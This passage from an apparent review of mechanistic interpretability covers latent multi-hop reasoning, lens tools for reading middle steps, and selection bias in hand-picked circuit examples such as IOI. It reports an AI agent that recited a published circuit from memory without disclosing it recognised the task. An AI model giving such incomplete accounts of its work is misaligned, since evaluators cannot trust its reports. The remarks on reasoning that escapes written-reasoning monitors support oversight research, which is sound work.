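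The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler contains no information about the answer, but it raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60% and its three-hop score from 18% to 34%. Extra tokens give a model more positions at which to compute, but not more layers, so a shortage of layers, which is Biran and colleagues' explanation, can't be the only limit on these models.

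The Gemini results are somewhat uncertain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any response that returned written reasoning as wrong. The model might occasionally have reasoned without the service returning the text, though Greenblatt thought there was only a small chance that this had inflated the scores much.

The choice of facts still mattered. With facts that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in retrieving the facts. When the prompt included tables of all the facts needed and repeated them with the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. That version is much easier because the model can match text in the tables without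 knowing anything about the subject.

Greenblatt also tested Leo Gao's January 2023 prediction that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. One of Gao's test questions was the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. A harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times.

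The model can look up the two facts the Euler sum needs at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. More generally, Greenblatt found that models were better at adding several facts than at following a chain of the same number of facts.

### Reading the middle step

As models do more steps without writing them down, monitoring their written reasoning reveals less, so researchers need other ways to read those steps. An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies the vector from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the vector had come from the last layer. Yang and colleagues based their score for "Stevie Wonder" on it. The tool works poorly if the model represents the same thing differently in different layers.

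The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to interpret neurons, corrects for such changes. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measured how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer affects the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get one matrix, J, for each layer. Applying the lens then takes one extra multiplication (again leaving aside a rescaling step):

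word scores = unembedding matrix × J × vector from the middle layer

The highest-scoring words are those that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging matters because a vector might lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. On the Dallas prompt, such a lens would ideally show "Texas" in the middle layers, even though the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

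Gurnee and colleagues report that the directions found by the lens matter for this kind of reasoning. When the researchers suppressed these directions, models could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but had trouble with more complex reasoning that they did not write out. Researchers can also use the lens for a test similar to the swap from Texas to California, by exchanging the strengths of two words' directions in a vector and leaving the rest unchanged.

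The original lens can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens, though the paper describes extensions to longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original average gives equal weight to every position in the texts, including some that add a lot of noise. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

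A model that works out an answer in steps should represent the intermediate results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example of (3 + 4) × 2, where the natural method produces a 7 that appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model uses that method, the 7 should be somewhere in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. A model that had memorised the answer, or one that relied entirely on a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, wouldn't need the intermediate step.

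Finding the middle step doesn't prove that the model used it. Biran and colleagues could read the middle entity from the activations in 41–78% of the questions that models got wrong, about as often as in the questions they got right. If a lens shows "Texas", researchers can test whether the model uses it by replacing its representation with that of "California" and seeing whether the answer changes.

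## How examples are picked, taught and reused

The Dallas question and the other showcase examples were convenient to study, and researchers have often been open about wanting convenient examples. Wang and colleagues, for instance, called their work on IOI "streetlight interpretability". Once researchers publish such an example, others teach it and test new tools on it, so the same few behaviours keep reappearing.

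### What researchers look for

In October 2022, Redwood Research asked the public to suggest more behaviours of GPT-2 small. It wanted behaviours that were common in training text, ideally so regular that a text search could find every instance. A simple heuristic should describe the behaviour, preferably one that could be written as a Python function. GPT-2 small also had to be able to do it, which ruled out a lot because the model was, in Redwood's words, "frankly not that good at most things".

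Redwood's favourites by these standards were induction and acronyms, such as completing "Big Government Agency (" with "BGA". IOI was slightly less suitable because it is harder to search for. One reader suggested converting units, as in "204 miles (329 km)". GPT-2 small usually got the format right but the number wrong, so researchers could use this example to study how the model chooses a format, but not how it converts miles to kilometres.

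Mueller and colleagues also say in *MIB* that a model should generally be good at a task for an analysis of how it does the task to mean much. This is reasonable, but it leaves few tasks to choose from for anyone who starts with a small model. In their tests, GPT-2 small got 92% of IOI sentences right, but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour and 0% of addition problems.

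Neel Nanda gave newcomers similar advice soon after the IOI paper came out. He recommended roughly algorithmic tasks with one natural right answer and one natural wrong one, each a single token. Longer answers are harder to study because the tokens after the first may be much easier to predict and may depend on simpler circuits. Nanda acknowledged that IOI was cherry-picked and said the field wanted research on less cherry-picked problems, but he thought beginners should start with something tractable.

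He applied the same advice in TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the software library he developed for looking inside language models. The tutorial calls tokens "a massive headache" and uses only names that are single tokens. This allows "Mary" but rules out "Tchaikovsky", which GPT-2 small splits into four tokens.

Activation patching also needs a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. For IOI, a researcher only has to change a name. It's much less clear what the matching prompt would be for a request to write a persuasive essay.

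Even for a simple task, the choice of comparison prompt can affect which circuit researchers find. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The researchers who found the circuit for this task used comparison prompts whose first year ended in 01, since this doesn't rule out later endings such as 12. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, the circuit can change substantially if that year ends in 00 instead.

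Researchers also prefer behaviours whose algorithm they can guess. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) explains that a clearly defined behaviour should have a circuit that is easier to interpret than the mixture of circuits behind a vague one. Nanda's tutorial encourages readers to work out how a transformer might do the task before running experiments. This gives them a hypothesis to test but also steers them away from tasks that nobody knows how to write as an algorithm.

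The usual methods favour behaviours that produce a clear diagram, though neither Redwood nor Nanda listed one as a requirement. Nanda keeps all the prompts in his tutorial the same length, partly to combine their results in one picture. If the repeated name is in the same place in every prompt, one column of a chart can represent it.

An example that failed to become a showcase helps to show how much these conveniences matter. In January 2024, Anthropic described its researchers' attempts to explain small networks that read handwritten digits. Networks without a hidden layer were fairly easy to explain, since each pixel counts for or against each digit. With one hidden layer, the neurons appeared inscrutable, and the researchers eventually switched to language models. The networks were tiny and the task is easy to learn, but no algorithm as obvious as "find the name that appears once" exists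 for recognising a 7.

### Harm pressure in multiple-choice questions

These preferences also affect how researchers study newer models and more consequential behaviour. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how a model withholds a right answer from someone who seems to have harmful plans in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*. They chose multiple-choice questions for their simplicity. One added statement triggers the behaviour, which can be measured by accuracy, and each question has two options, only one of which is right.

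Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions written for the test. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what it would get by guessing.

Goel and colleagues considered three explanations, two of which didn't fit the evidence. One was that the statement might change which answer the model represents as correct, but a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. Another was that the model might select the right answer and then reverse its choice in a later layer, but the attention heads that normally select the answer were already dividing their attention about equally between the two options.

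The remaining explanation was that something interfered with those heads. An attention head attends to positions whose keys match its query. The researchers found that a refusal feature affecting the query and harm-detection features affecting the keys together lowered the heads' attention to the right answer. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%.

Increasing harm detection on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, but suppressing it on the right answer didn't reliably restore accuracy. The researchers suggest that many features may contribute to harm detection, and they present the work as preliminary.

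The two-option questions share some of IOI's conveniences, such as a single right answer and a contrasting prompt that is easy to write. Their subject is much closer to what people worry about than IOI's sentences about Mary and John, so a convenient example doesn't have to be trivial. But a model can withhold help in many more ways when the question is open, and the multiple-choice version can't show which of them depend on the same mechanism. Goel and colleagues began to address this by finding similar interactions when users describe medical symptoms or ask for a fake invoice.

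### Learning on a solved example

TransformerLens' documentation lists the IOI tutorial under the heading "Where To Start". Another tutorial, *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, suggests the IOI paper's results as an overview of the field, and its first step is to load GPT-2 small. In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research trained people to do similar work through REMIX, a month-long programme in which participants tried to explain model behaviours and test their explanations with causal scrubbing.

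IOI is useful for teaching because a beginner can get a recognisable result in an afternoon and compare it with a published one, as Nanda's tutorial shows. The tutorial uses eight sentences, two from each of four templates, so that each name in a pair is the right answer once. This cancels out an irrelevant preference in the model's last step, which favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit. The average logit difference is 3.55, almost the same as Wang and colleagues found with 100,000 sentences, although it ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 across individual sentences.

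But working on a solved problem is different from doing research. Nanda says in the tutorial that he is "cheating somewhat, since I know the answer", and that he has sacrificed rigour for speed. He also designed the code so that people could copy it into projects on other tasks and models. Anyone who copies it starts with a method suited to short sentences of equal length with two possible answers, so they will find it easiest to choose another task of the same kind.

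### Published circuits as answer keys

Arthur Conmy, who had also co-written the IOI paper, and his colleagues used the IOI circuit as a reference for testing software. They divided circuit research into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success, then decide which parts of the model to examine, and finally patch the connections between those parts to find out which matter. Their program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the last step.

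ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each connection, it replaces the information passing through with what would have passed through on a contrasting prompt. It then compares the model's predicted probabilities with the original ones, and removes the connection permanently if

distance from the full model without the connection − distance with it < threshold

The distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A higher threshold removes more connections and leaves a smaller circuit.

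To test ACDC, Conmy and colleagues compared its circuits with "canonical" ones from earlier papers. Each connection ACDC kept counted as correct if it was in the published circuit and as a false alarm otherwise. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The 68 connections covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

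Other results depended heavily on the settings. On a task that involved completing code documentation, ACDC did best with a measure designed for that task. But on IOI it did worse with the logit difference, the measure Wang and colleagues had used. On two small transformers built to follow a known algorithm, it did badly with contrasting prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zero. Researchers studying a new behaviour can't tell which setting worked in this way, because they don't already know the right circuit.

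Conmy and colleagues called their measures imperfect and said ACDC was not robust. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* is less careful. It describes ACDC as having rediscovered complete circuits without human intervention, even though people had chosen the behaviours, prompts and measures.

Researchers still test new tools this way. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports better results than its rivals on IOI but worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. It suggests that Greater-Than may be harder because many answers are correct, a complication that Nanda advised beginners to avoid. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S^3martCirc*, call the IOI circuit a "ground-truth circuit" and measure how much of it each method recovers. When comparing settings for their own method, they report this figure but also consider the method's effect on the model's accuracy.

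Acronyms, one of Redwood's favourites in 2022, have been reused in a similar way. In 2024, García-Carrasco and colleagues published a circuit for predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. Zheng and colleagues used this circuit as their other reference, and their method recovered four of its eight heads.

A published circuit used to score circuit-finding tools may be wrong. Wang and colleagues' own tests showed that the IOI circuit was incomplete, and Zhang and colleagues later reproduced many more of GPT-2 small's mistakes by restoring heads that the circuit had left out. A tool that found those heads would be marked down for false positives. If its developers then adjusted it to improve its score, they would be tuning it to repeat the 2022 circuit's omissions. They could also cite its agreement with the published circuit as new evidence for that circuit, even though they had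 adjusted the tool to match it.

In *CircuitKIT* (2026), the best group of methods found circuits that fully restored GPT-2 small's behaviour on IOI in a patching test, but contained only 60–67% of the 15 published heads used for comparison. *CircuitKIT* recommends reporting this overlap alongside other scores, because faithfulness alone can't distinguish the published circuit from an equally faithful alternative. That is true, but overlap doesn't show which circuit is the better explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that different combinations of methods and measures find different parts of the IOI circuit, and that none recovers all of it. The methods may be missing parts of the circuit, or the published circuit may not be the right target.

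### A benchmark with two less familiar tasks

Mueller and colleagues tried to avoid some of these problems when they designed *MIB* in 2025. They chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively. They also chose two kinds of multiple-choice question because these had been studied less, one about the colour of an object described in the prompt and the other about school science. They warned that repeated work on the same tasks "can lead to hill-climbing on narrow distributions", meaning that methods improve on those tasks but not in general.

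Each task also has a private test set. The one for IOI contains names and objects that don't appear in the public examples, so a method can't do well just by fitting the public ones.

For ordinary language models, *MIB* doesn't use published circuits as answer keys. It scores each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, using a version of faithfulness:

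faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

One measure scores methods on how well they find the parts that help the model do the task, and another on how closely they match the full model, including the parts that make it worse at the task. The team also trained a model to do indirect object identification (IOI) with a circuit they had specified in advance, so that they would have one case in which the right circuit was certain.

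This is much better than counting recovered heads, but the new tasks are much like the old ones. Their answers are still single letters, and each prompt comes with a contrasting version. GPT-2 small, which researchers used to develop many of the field's methods, gets only 3% of the science questions right, so they need a larger model to study these tasks.

### An AI agent that knew the answers

Published circuits are even less reliable as answer keys when the tool being tested was trained on the papers that describe them. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues reported on an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that tries to explain what each part of a circuit does. The agent received a list of the parts and 20 example prompts. It could then propose hypotheses, write new prompts and run experiments, and it averaged about 14 tool calls per part. GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations with those in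 six published circuit analyses.

The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that wrote its explanations from a fixed set of experimental results, without running any further tests. The score did not depend on how either system reached its conclusions.

Claude could recite the IOI circuit without running any experiments, and GPT-5 showed signs of knowing it too. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because it never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis and seldom used the paper's vocabulary. When the task was tracking which object is in which box, Claude didn't recall the published circuit but could guess a similar algorithm. The researchers point out that guessing is easier when the literature covers only a few well-known behaviours.

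To test whether the systems were using the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Both systems' explanations became much worse once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the systems can't have relied on memory alone. With less shuffling, their performance hardly changed. They may have picked out the real pattern despite the noise, or relied on what they already knew.

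Some disagreements came from errors in the published papers. For example, a Pythia head labelled a "previous-token head" attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published label.

The researchers therefore proposed a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's predictions very little. The test uses this to score, from −1 to 1, whether the heads in a group resemble one another more than they resemble heads in other groups. The published groups for IOI in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups, so the 2022 labels reflect real similarities. Published groups scored higher than random ones on all five tasks, but only 0.02 on a task about coloured objects. On acronyms, the agent's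 best attempt scored 0.30 and the published groups 0.16.

### The case for shared examples

Much of this criticism was possible only because so many people had studied the same examples. Wang and colleagues had named specific heads in a model anyone can download, so other researchers could discover that the IOI circuit behaves misleadingly on longer sentences and fails to reproduce the model's mistakes. If every group had studied a different behaviour in a different model, these errors would have been much harder to find, and nobody could have compared methods on equal terms.

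Researchers can also use reference circuits to find faults in their measures. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) collected 1,680 outputs from four circuit-finding methods on 14 tasks and tested the circuits on new prompts. It found that the worse of two circuits could score higher on faithfulness, even when both were the same size and came from the same method. The reference circuits were useful for comparison, but they were not always the best available. The IOI reference circuit scored 99% on the new prompts, above every method's average, but the one for the code documentation task scored only 34%, and several methods found better circuits.

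A shared example is therefore more useful as a common object of study than as an answer key. Researchers can avoid uncertain answers by building known circuits into models, but Bayat Makou and colleagues note concerns that results from such models may not carry over to ordinarily trained ones. They also point out that a model may not divide its work into the tasks that researchers usually define before looking for circuits, and a better answer key would not remove that doubt.

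## What hand-picked successes can and cannot show

The five showcase examples have fared very differently in later tests. The table compares how far each one generalises to other inputs for the same task, other models, other tasks in the same model, and other methods.

| Example | System studied | Belief drawn from it | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car detector | InceptionV1, an image classifier | Networks deliberately mix unrelated features in single neurons to save space | No sense so far | Other models: retrained versions had much cleaner neurons. Other methods: neurons look clearer when researchers study their outputs |
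| Induction heads | Small transformers, then models of up to 13 billion parameters | These heads are the main source of in-context learning | Other inputs: the heads copy random tokens as well as ordinary text. Other models: they recur at many sizes | Other tasks: few-shot learning depends more on other heads. Other methods: the answer changes with the measure |
| Modular addition | A one-layer transformer trained only on this task | Researchers can explain a whole network, which adds by rotating around a circle | Other inputs: the explanation covers every possible question. Other models: waves recur | Other models: the exact algorithm varies. Other methods: a re-examination of similar networks disputes the role of attention |
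| Indirect object identification (IOI) | GPT-2 small | A small circuit explains a natural behaviour of a language model | Other inputs: the same main heads matter. Other models: the algorithm looks stable within the Pythia family | Other inputs: the circuit goes wrong when both names repeat. Other methods: its score falls under stricter tests |
| Two-hop recall | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Language models retrieve an unstated middle fact | Other inputs: it works for some other places. Other models: partial evidence in several | Other inputs: models did badly when the middle fact was a year |

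Researchers explained more of the modular addition network than of any other system in the table, but networks trained on the same task can differ in how they add. Induction heads recur much more reliably. *Case Studies*, an online comparison of published claims about mechanisms, gives modular addition its highest rating, but that rating applies only to the small network studied. It rates induction heads a step lower and the IOI circuit a step below that. It also credits researchers with explaining every weight matrix in the modular addition network. That seems too generous now that researchers disagree about what attention does in such networks.

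The broad beliefs also held up less well than the narrow findings they were based on. For example, induction heads do copy text as Elhage and colleagues described, but they explain less of in-context learning than many people had concluded.

### Which mechanisms should carry over

Trott attributes the success of induction heads to their being defined in terms of tokens and directly useful for predicting the next one, and expects other mechanisms with these properties to generalise too. It also helps if the same operation can extend to more abstract cases, as when a head matches words with similar meanings instead of identical tokens.

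Trott drew these criteria partly from induction heads, so induction heads can't also test them. The other language examples are a better test. "Indirect object" and "capital of a state" are human concepts, and the mechanisms behind them have generalised less well, as the theory predicts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) adds a little evidence. To compare IOI sentences of different lengths, researchers have to divide them into matching segments. In Llama-3-8B, segments chosen by a language model gave slightly more faithful circuits than segments designed by people. The paper suggests that the human design suited GPT-2 small and may have missed details of how the larger model does the task.

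Modular addition is a harder case for the theory. Its inputs and outputs are single tokens, and training rewards only this task, so by these criteria the mechanism should recur very reliably. The ability does recur, because training selects for it, but the algorithm varies, because training doesn't determine how the network does the task. The number of easy ways to do it probably matters too. A transformer has few simpler ways to copy from earlier text than using a pair of heads in different layers, but it can add numbers on a circle in several ways.

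Trott's experiment with previous-token heads shows how far findings can generalise in a favourable case. A single curve relating the strongest such head to training time explained 95% of the variation across the Pythia models. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads became stronger. Someone who had studied one of these models could therefore predict roughly when the heads would appear in another, but could not predict where in the model they would appear.

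Even a mechanism found in every available model might not be typical of language models in general. Trott points out that companies and researchers build models for their own purposes, so existing models are not a representative sample of all possible models.

### How 10% can look like 80%

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the choice of examples can matter. Suppose a model has 1,000 behaviours that researchers could study, and 10% of them have clean circuits that a person could describe in a few steps. Researchers screen for clearly defined tasks, which selects 80% of the behaviours with clean circuits and 10% of the rest. They then publish 90% of their clean results and 20% of their messy ones.

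| | Clean | Messy | Share that is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All behaviours | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pass the screen | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Published | 72 | 18 | 80% |

A reader of these papers would find that four in five behaviours have clean circuits, although the true figure is one in ten. Nobody has to exaggerate or make a mistake for this to happen. The same result in terms of odds is:

odds of clean among published cases = (10 ÷ 90) × (80 ÷ 10) × (90 ÷ 20) = 4 to 1

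Together, the two filters multiply the odds that a case is clean by 36. If only 1% of behaviours had clean circuits, 27% of published cases would still be clean, and if half did, 97% would be. A reader who knew how strong the filters were could calculate the true share from the published share, but nobody has measured their strength.

There is some evidence that choosing sharply defined tasks would favour clean circuits. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for algorithmic tasks were compact and preserved most of a model's behaviour, while circuits for ordinary language tasks were larger and preserved less. Results also varied among the language tasks. In Pythia-2.8B, a circuit for recalling facts had 234 parts and a preservation score of 0.88, while a circuit for HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending to a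 passage, had 612 parts and a score of 0.76.

A random sample would avoid this problem, but it would have to be fairly large to support a strong claim. Suppose that researchers pick behaviours at random and explain every one. To be 95% confident that they would fail on fewer than 5% of all behaviours, they need 59 successes in a row, because

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049

If the failure rate were 5% or more, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be less than 5%. Five successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 45%, and even that assumes the five were drawn at random.

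### Selecting on the outcome

Political scientists call a similar mistake selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases because they share the outcome to be explained. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) illustrates it with research on economic growth. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies were all growing fast. All five governments kept workers under tight control, and many of the scholars concluded that this control contributed to growth.

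Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression, from 1 for free unions to 4 for illegal or fully controlled ones, and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. The original scholars couldn't have noticed this because they looked only at countries that grew quickly.

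Many published circuits consist of a few attention heads that work in readable steps. These examples alone do not show that networks generally work this way, or that a few heads with large effects are a sign that a behaviour has a simple explanation. To check, researchers would have to look for the same features in behaviours they had failed to explain, and they seldom publish such failures. Anthropic's account of its unsuccessful work on handwritten digits is an exception.

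Selecting cases by something correlated with the outcome causes the same problem as selecting by the outcome itself, so interpretability researchers may face it even if they choose a task before they know whether they will succeed. When Geddes looked only at East Asia, repression seemed to explain 56% of the variation in growth. East Asian economies had grown unusually fast, so choosing countries by region amounted to choosing them by growth. Choosing clearly defined tasks in interpretability probably has a similar effect.

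Comparing successes with failures can change a conclusion even when the study is small. Geddes re-examined the sociologist Theda Skocpol's argument that foreign military threats help to cause revolutions, which relied mainly on France, Russia and China. Among Latin American countries with the social structure the argument required, Geddes found seven serious defeats with no revolution in the following 20 years, two revolutions without such a defeat, and only one case, Bolivia, that fitted the argument. Biran and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers in two-hop recall. If they had studied only the right answers, they might have concluded that retrieving the middle entity was enough to answer correctly.

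Geddes did not want political scientists to stop studying single cases. Such studies are good for working out in detail how something happens and for suggesting theories, but they can't test the theories they suggest.

### When one case is enough

The best defence of hand-picked examples is that some important claims need only one. The swap from Texas to California, for example, is strong evidence against the view that language models can answer such questions only from memorised associations. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" in this sense. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it.

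A single unrepresentative example can support an existence claim, but only if the example is right, and selection can make that less likely. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias in political science, argues that researchers should worry about such bias even if they don't care whether their findings generalise. In interpretability, one reason is that a researcher may examine many candidate circuits and report the best. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals are then too optimistic. If a researcher tests 20 useless circuits, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.25% per circuit.

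In a well-known 2009 demonstration of this problem, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions of its brain appeared to respond to human emotions, because the standard analysis they used tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several interpretability methods, including some that search for circuits, can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, even though these networks have no learned mechanisms. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of a network and checking that the real one gives a clearly stronger result.

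Correcting for the number of tests would not solve everything because, according to the paper, several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, particularly when more than one pathway can produce the behaviour on its own.

To guard against fooling themselves, Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of their interventions, and they tried to run these experiments only after choosing which cases to present. They did not formally preregister their hypotheses.

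The car circuit shows the risk of basing a belief on one example. One example would have been enough if the original interpretation had been right, but when Cammarata withdrew that interpretation, there was no second example to support the belief.

### The comparison with model organisms

Wang and colleagues compared their work on GPT-2 small with biologists' use of model organisms. This is a serious argument, because biologists have learned a great deal from species and traits that they chose for convenience. In the 19th century, Gregor Mendel chose to study pea traits with two clearly distinct forms, such as round or wrinkled seeds, and his account of inheritance still turned out to apply far beyond peas.

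Some of Mendel's findings generalised much better than others. Many kinds of animals and plants inherit discrete genes, but unlike the pea traits he studied, most traits depend on more than one gene. Human height, for instance, depends on thousands of genetic differences. It would have been wrong to conclude from his peas that most traits come in two forms. By analogy, attention heads that copy text could be common in language models even if few behaviours have a circuit as tidy as the published ones.

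Biologists can also expect similarities between species because species inherit their genes from common ancestors. Neural networks usually don't descend from one another. Two models may be similar because their architectures, training methods and data are similar, but researchers don't yet know how similar these have to be for a given mechanism to recur. Models also change faster than species do. Olah and colleagues recognised in 2020 that if circuits were not largely universal, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

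Trott draws a lesson from neuroscience, where researchers can make general claims about types of cell even though networks of biological neurons vary in their mechanisms. They compare the cells' function, gene activity, timing and connections, and don't assume that cells which match in one respect will match in the others. Interpretability researchers have begun to make such comparisons for induction heads and previous-token heads, but not for most published circuits.

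### Do the same parts recur?

Another defence of narrow examples is that models reuse their parts, so understanding one circuit helps with understanding others. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites the presence of induction heads in several circuits as evidence that findings about components generalise. Further support comes from GPT-2 medium, where the IOI circuit and a circuit for naming the colours of objects share 78% of their attention heads.

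But a part may appear in two circuits simply because the model needs it for everything. A computer's power supply is necessary for both a spreadsheet and a game, and this says nothing about whether the two programs work alike. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this by comparing six tasks, including unrelated ones such as addition and school science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they removed the parts that recurred in the circuits for at least half of the examples. They then calculated:

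specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage on average as removing the task's own circuit. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks.

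Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to a task, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but the neurons changed from one example of a task to the next. For a typical example, recurring neurons made up about 4% of the circuit, compared with 78–89% for the larger parts. Li and Subramani therefore found that the parts that recurred across examples were mostly not the parts that were specific to a task.

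This means that a high overlap needs a baseline from unrelated tasks before anyone can treat it as evidence of a shared algorithm. It doesn't refute the 78% figure, which counted only attention heads, whereas MLP blocks made up a large part of these circuits. Overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. On a scale from 0 to 1, one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

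Li and Subramani also suggest a more positive interpretation, that models may generalise partly by reusing the same basic operations. If so, the shared components deserve study in their own right, but the diagram of one task's circuit still wouldn't be a guide to another task.

### The charge of cherry-picking

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that the field's narrow scope may lead to "cherry-picked" achievements. Some critics in AI safety go further, objecting that researchers rarely explained why they had chosen a particular task, so readers couldn't tell how many others they had tried or rejected. A study can look much more convincing than it should if the researchers searched for a task that works without reporting the search.

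The critics also think that these tasks give researchers an unfair advantage. A person can guess how a program might find the name that appears only once, then look for those steps in the network. But people use neural networks mainly for problems they don't know how to program. On those problems, forming a good hypothesis may be the hardest part, and success with easy tasks is little evidence that researchers can do it. Finally, a field that judges methods by their best examples will tend to develop methods that do well in the best case, whereas safety depends more on the average and worst cases.

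One reply is that new fields have to begin with problems they can solve. The critics largely accept this, but think that too much of the field's effort has gone into exploratory work on simple tasks. Another reply is that some researchers, including Wang and colleagues, were open about how they chose their tasks. This answers the suspicion that they hid a search for tasks that would work, but it doesn't make the tasks more representative.

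A better reply is that a cherry-picked explanation can still be correct. The critics themselves praised the work on curve detectors and modular addition as thorough. Their criticism is most damaging when someone uses a correct explanation of one behaviour to support a claim about networks in general. This still happens in a mild form. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* cites induction heads and IOI as the strongest evidence for the field's approach, though it acknowledges that most detailed analyses have used small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks.

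Automated methods might remove some of the advantage of guessing the algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues designed attribution graphs partly to find mechanisms they hadn't thought of, and they say many of their results surprised them. But they still chose which prompts to study and which results to present.

### Attempts to measure a base rate

Researchers could answer much of this criticism by measuring how often their methods succeed, but few do. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that attribution graphs succeed a quarter of the time. In about half of the poems they examined, they also found features for a planned rhyme before the model wrote the line. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their tools miss some plans.

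A different approach is to give published circuits a common set of tests. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this with six circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had built from known programs, so the right circuit was certain. The other four were circuits that people had found by hand: IOI, induction, Greater-Than and the completion of code documentation (docstrings). An ideal circuit should pass three tests:

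- **Equivalence:** the circuit does the task about as well as the full model.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the rest of the model's performance no longer has any relationship to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no unnecessary connections. To judge this, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and compared the effect of removing a real connection with that of removing an added one.

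| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Apart from the built-in circuits, only two passed any of the three tests, and both came from very small transformers. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

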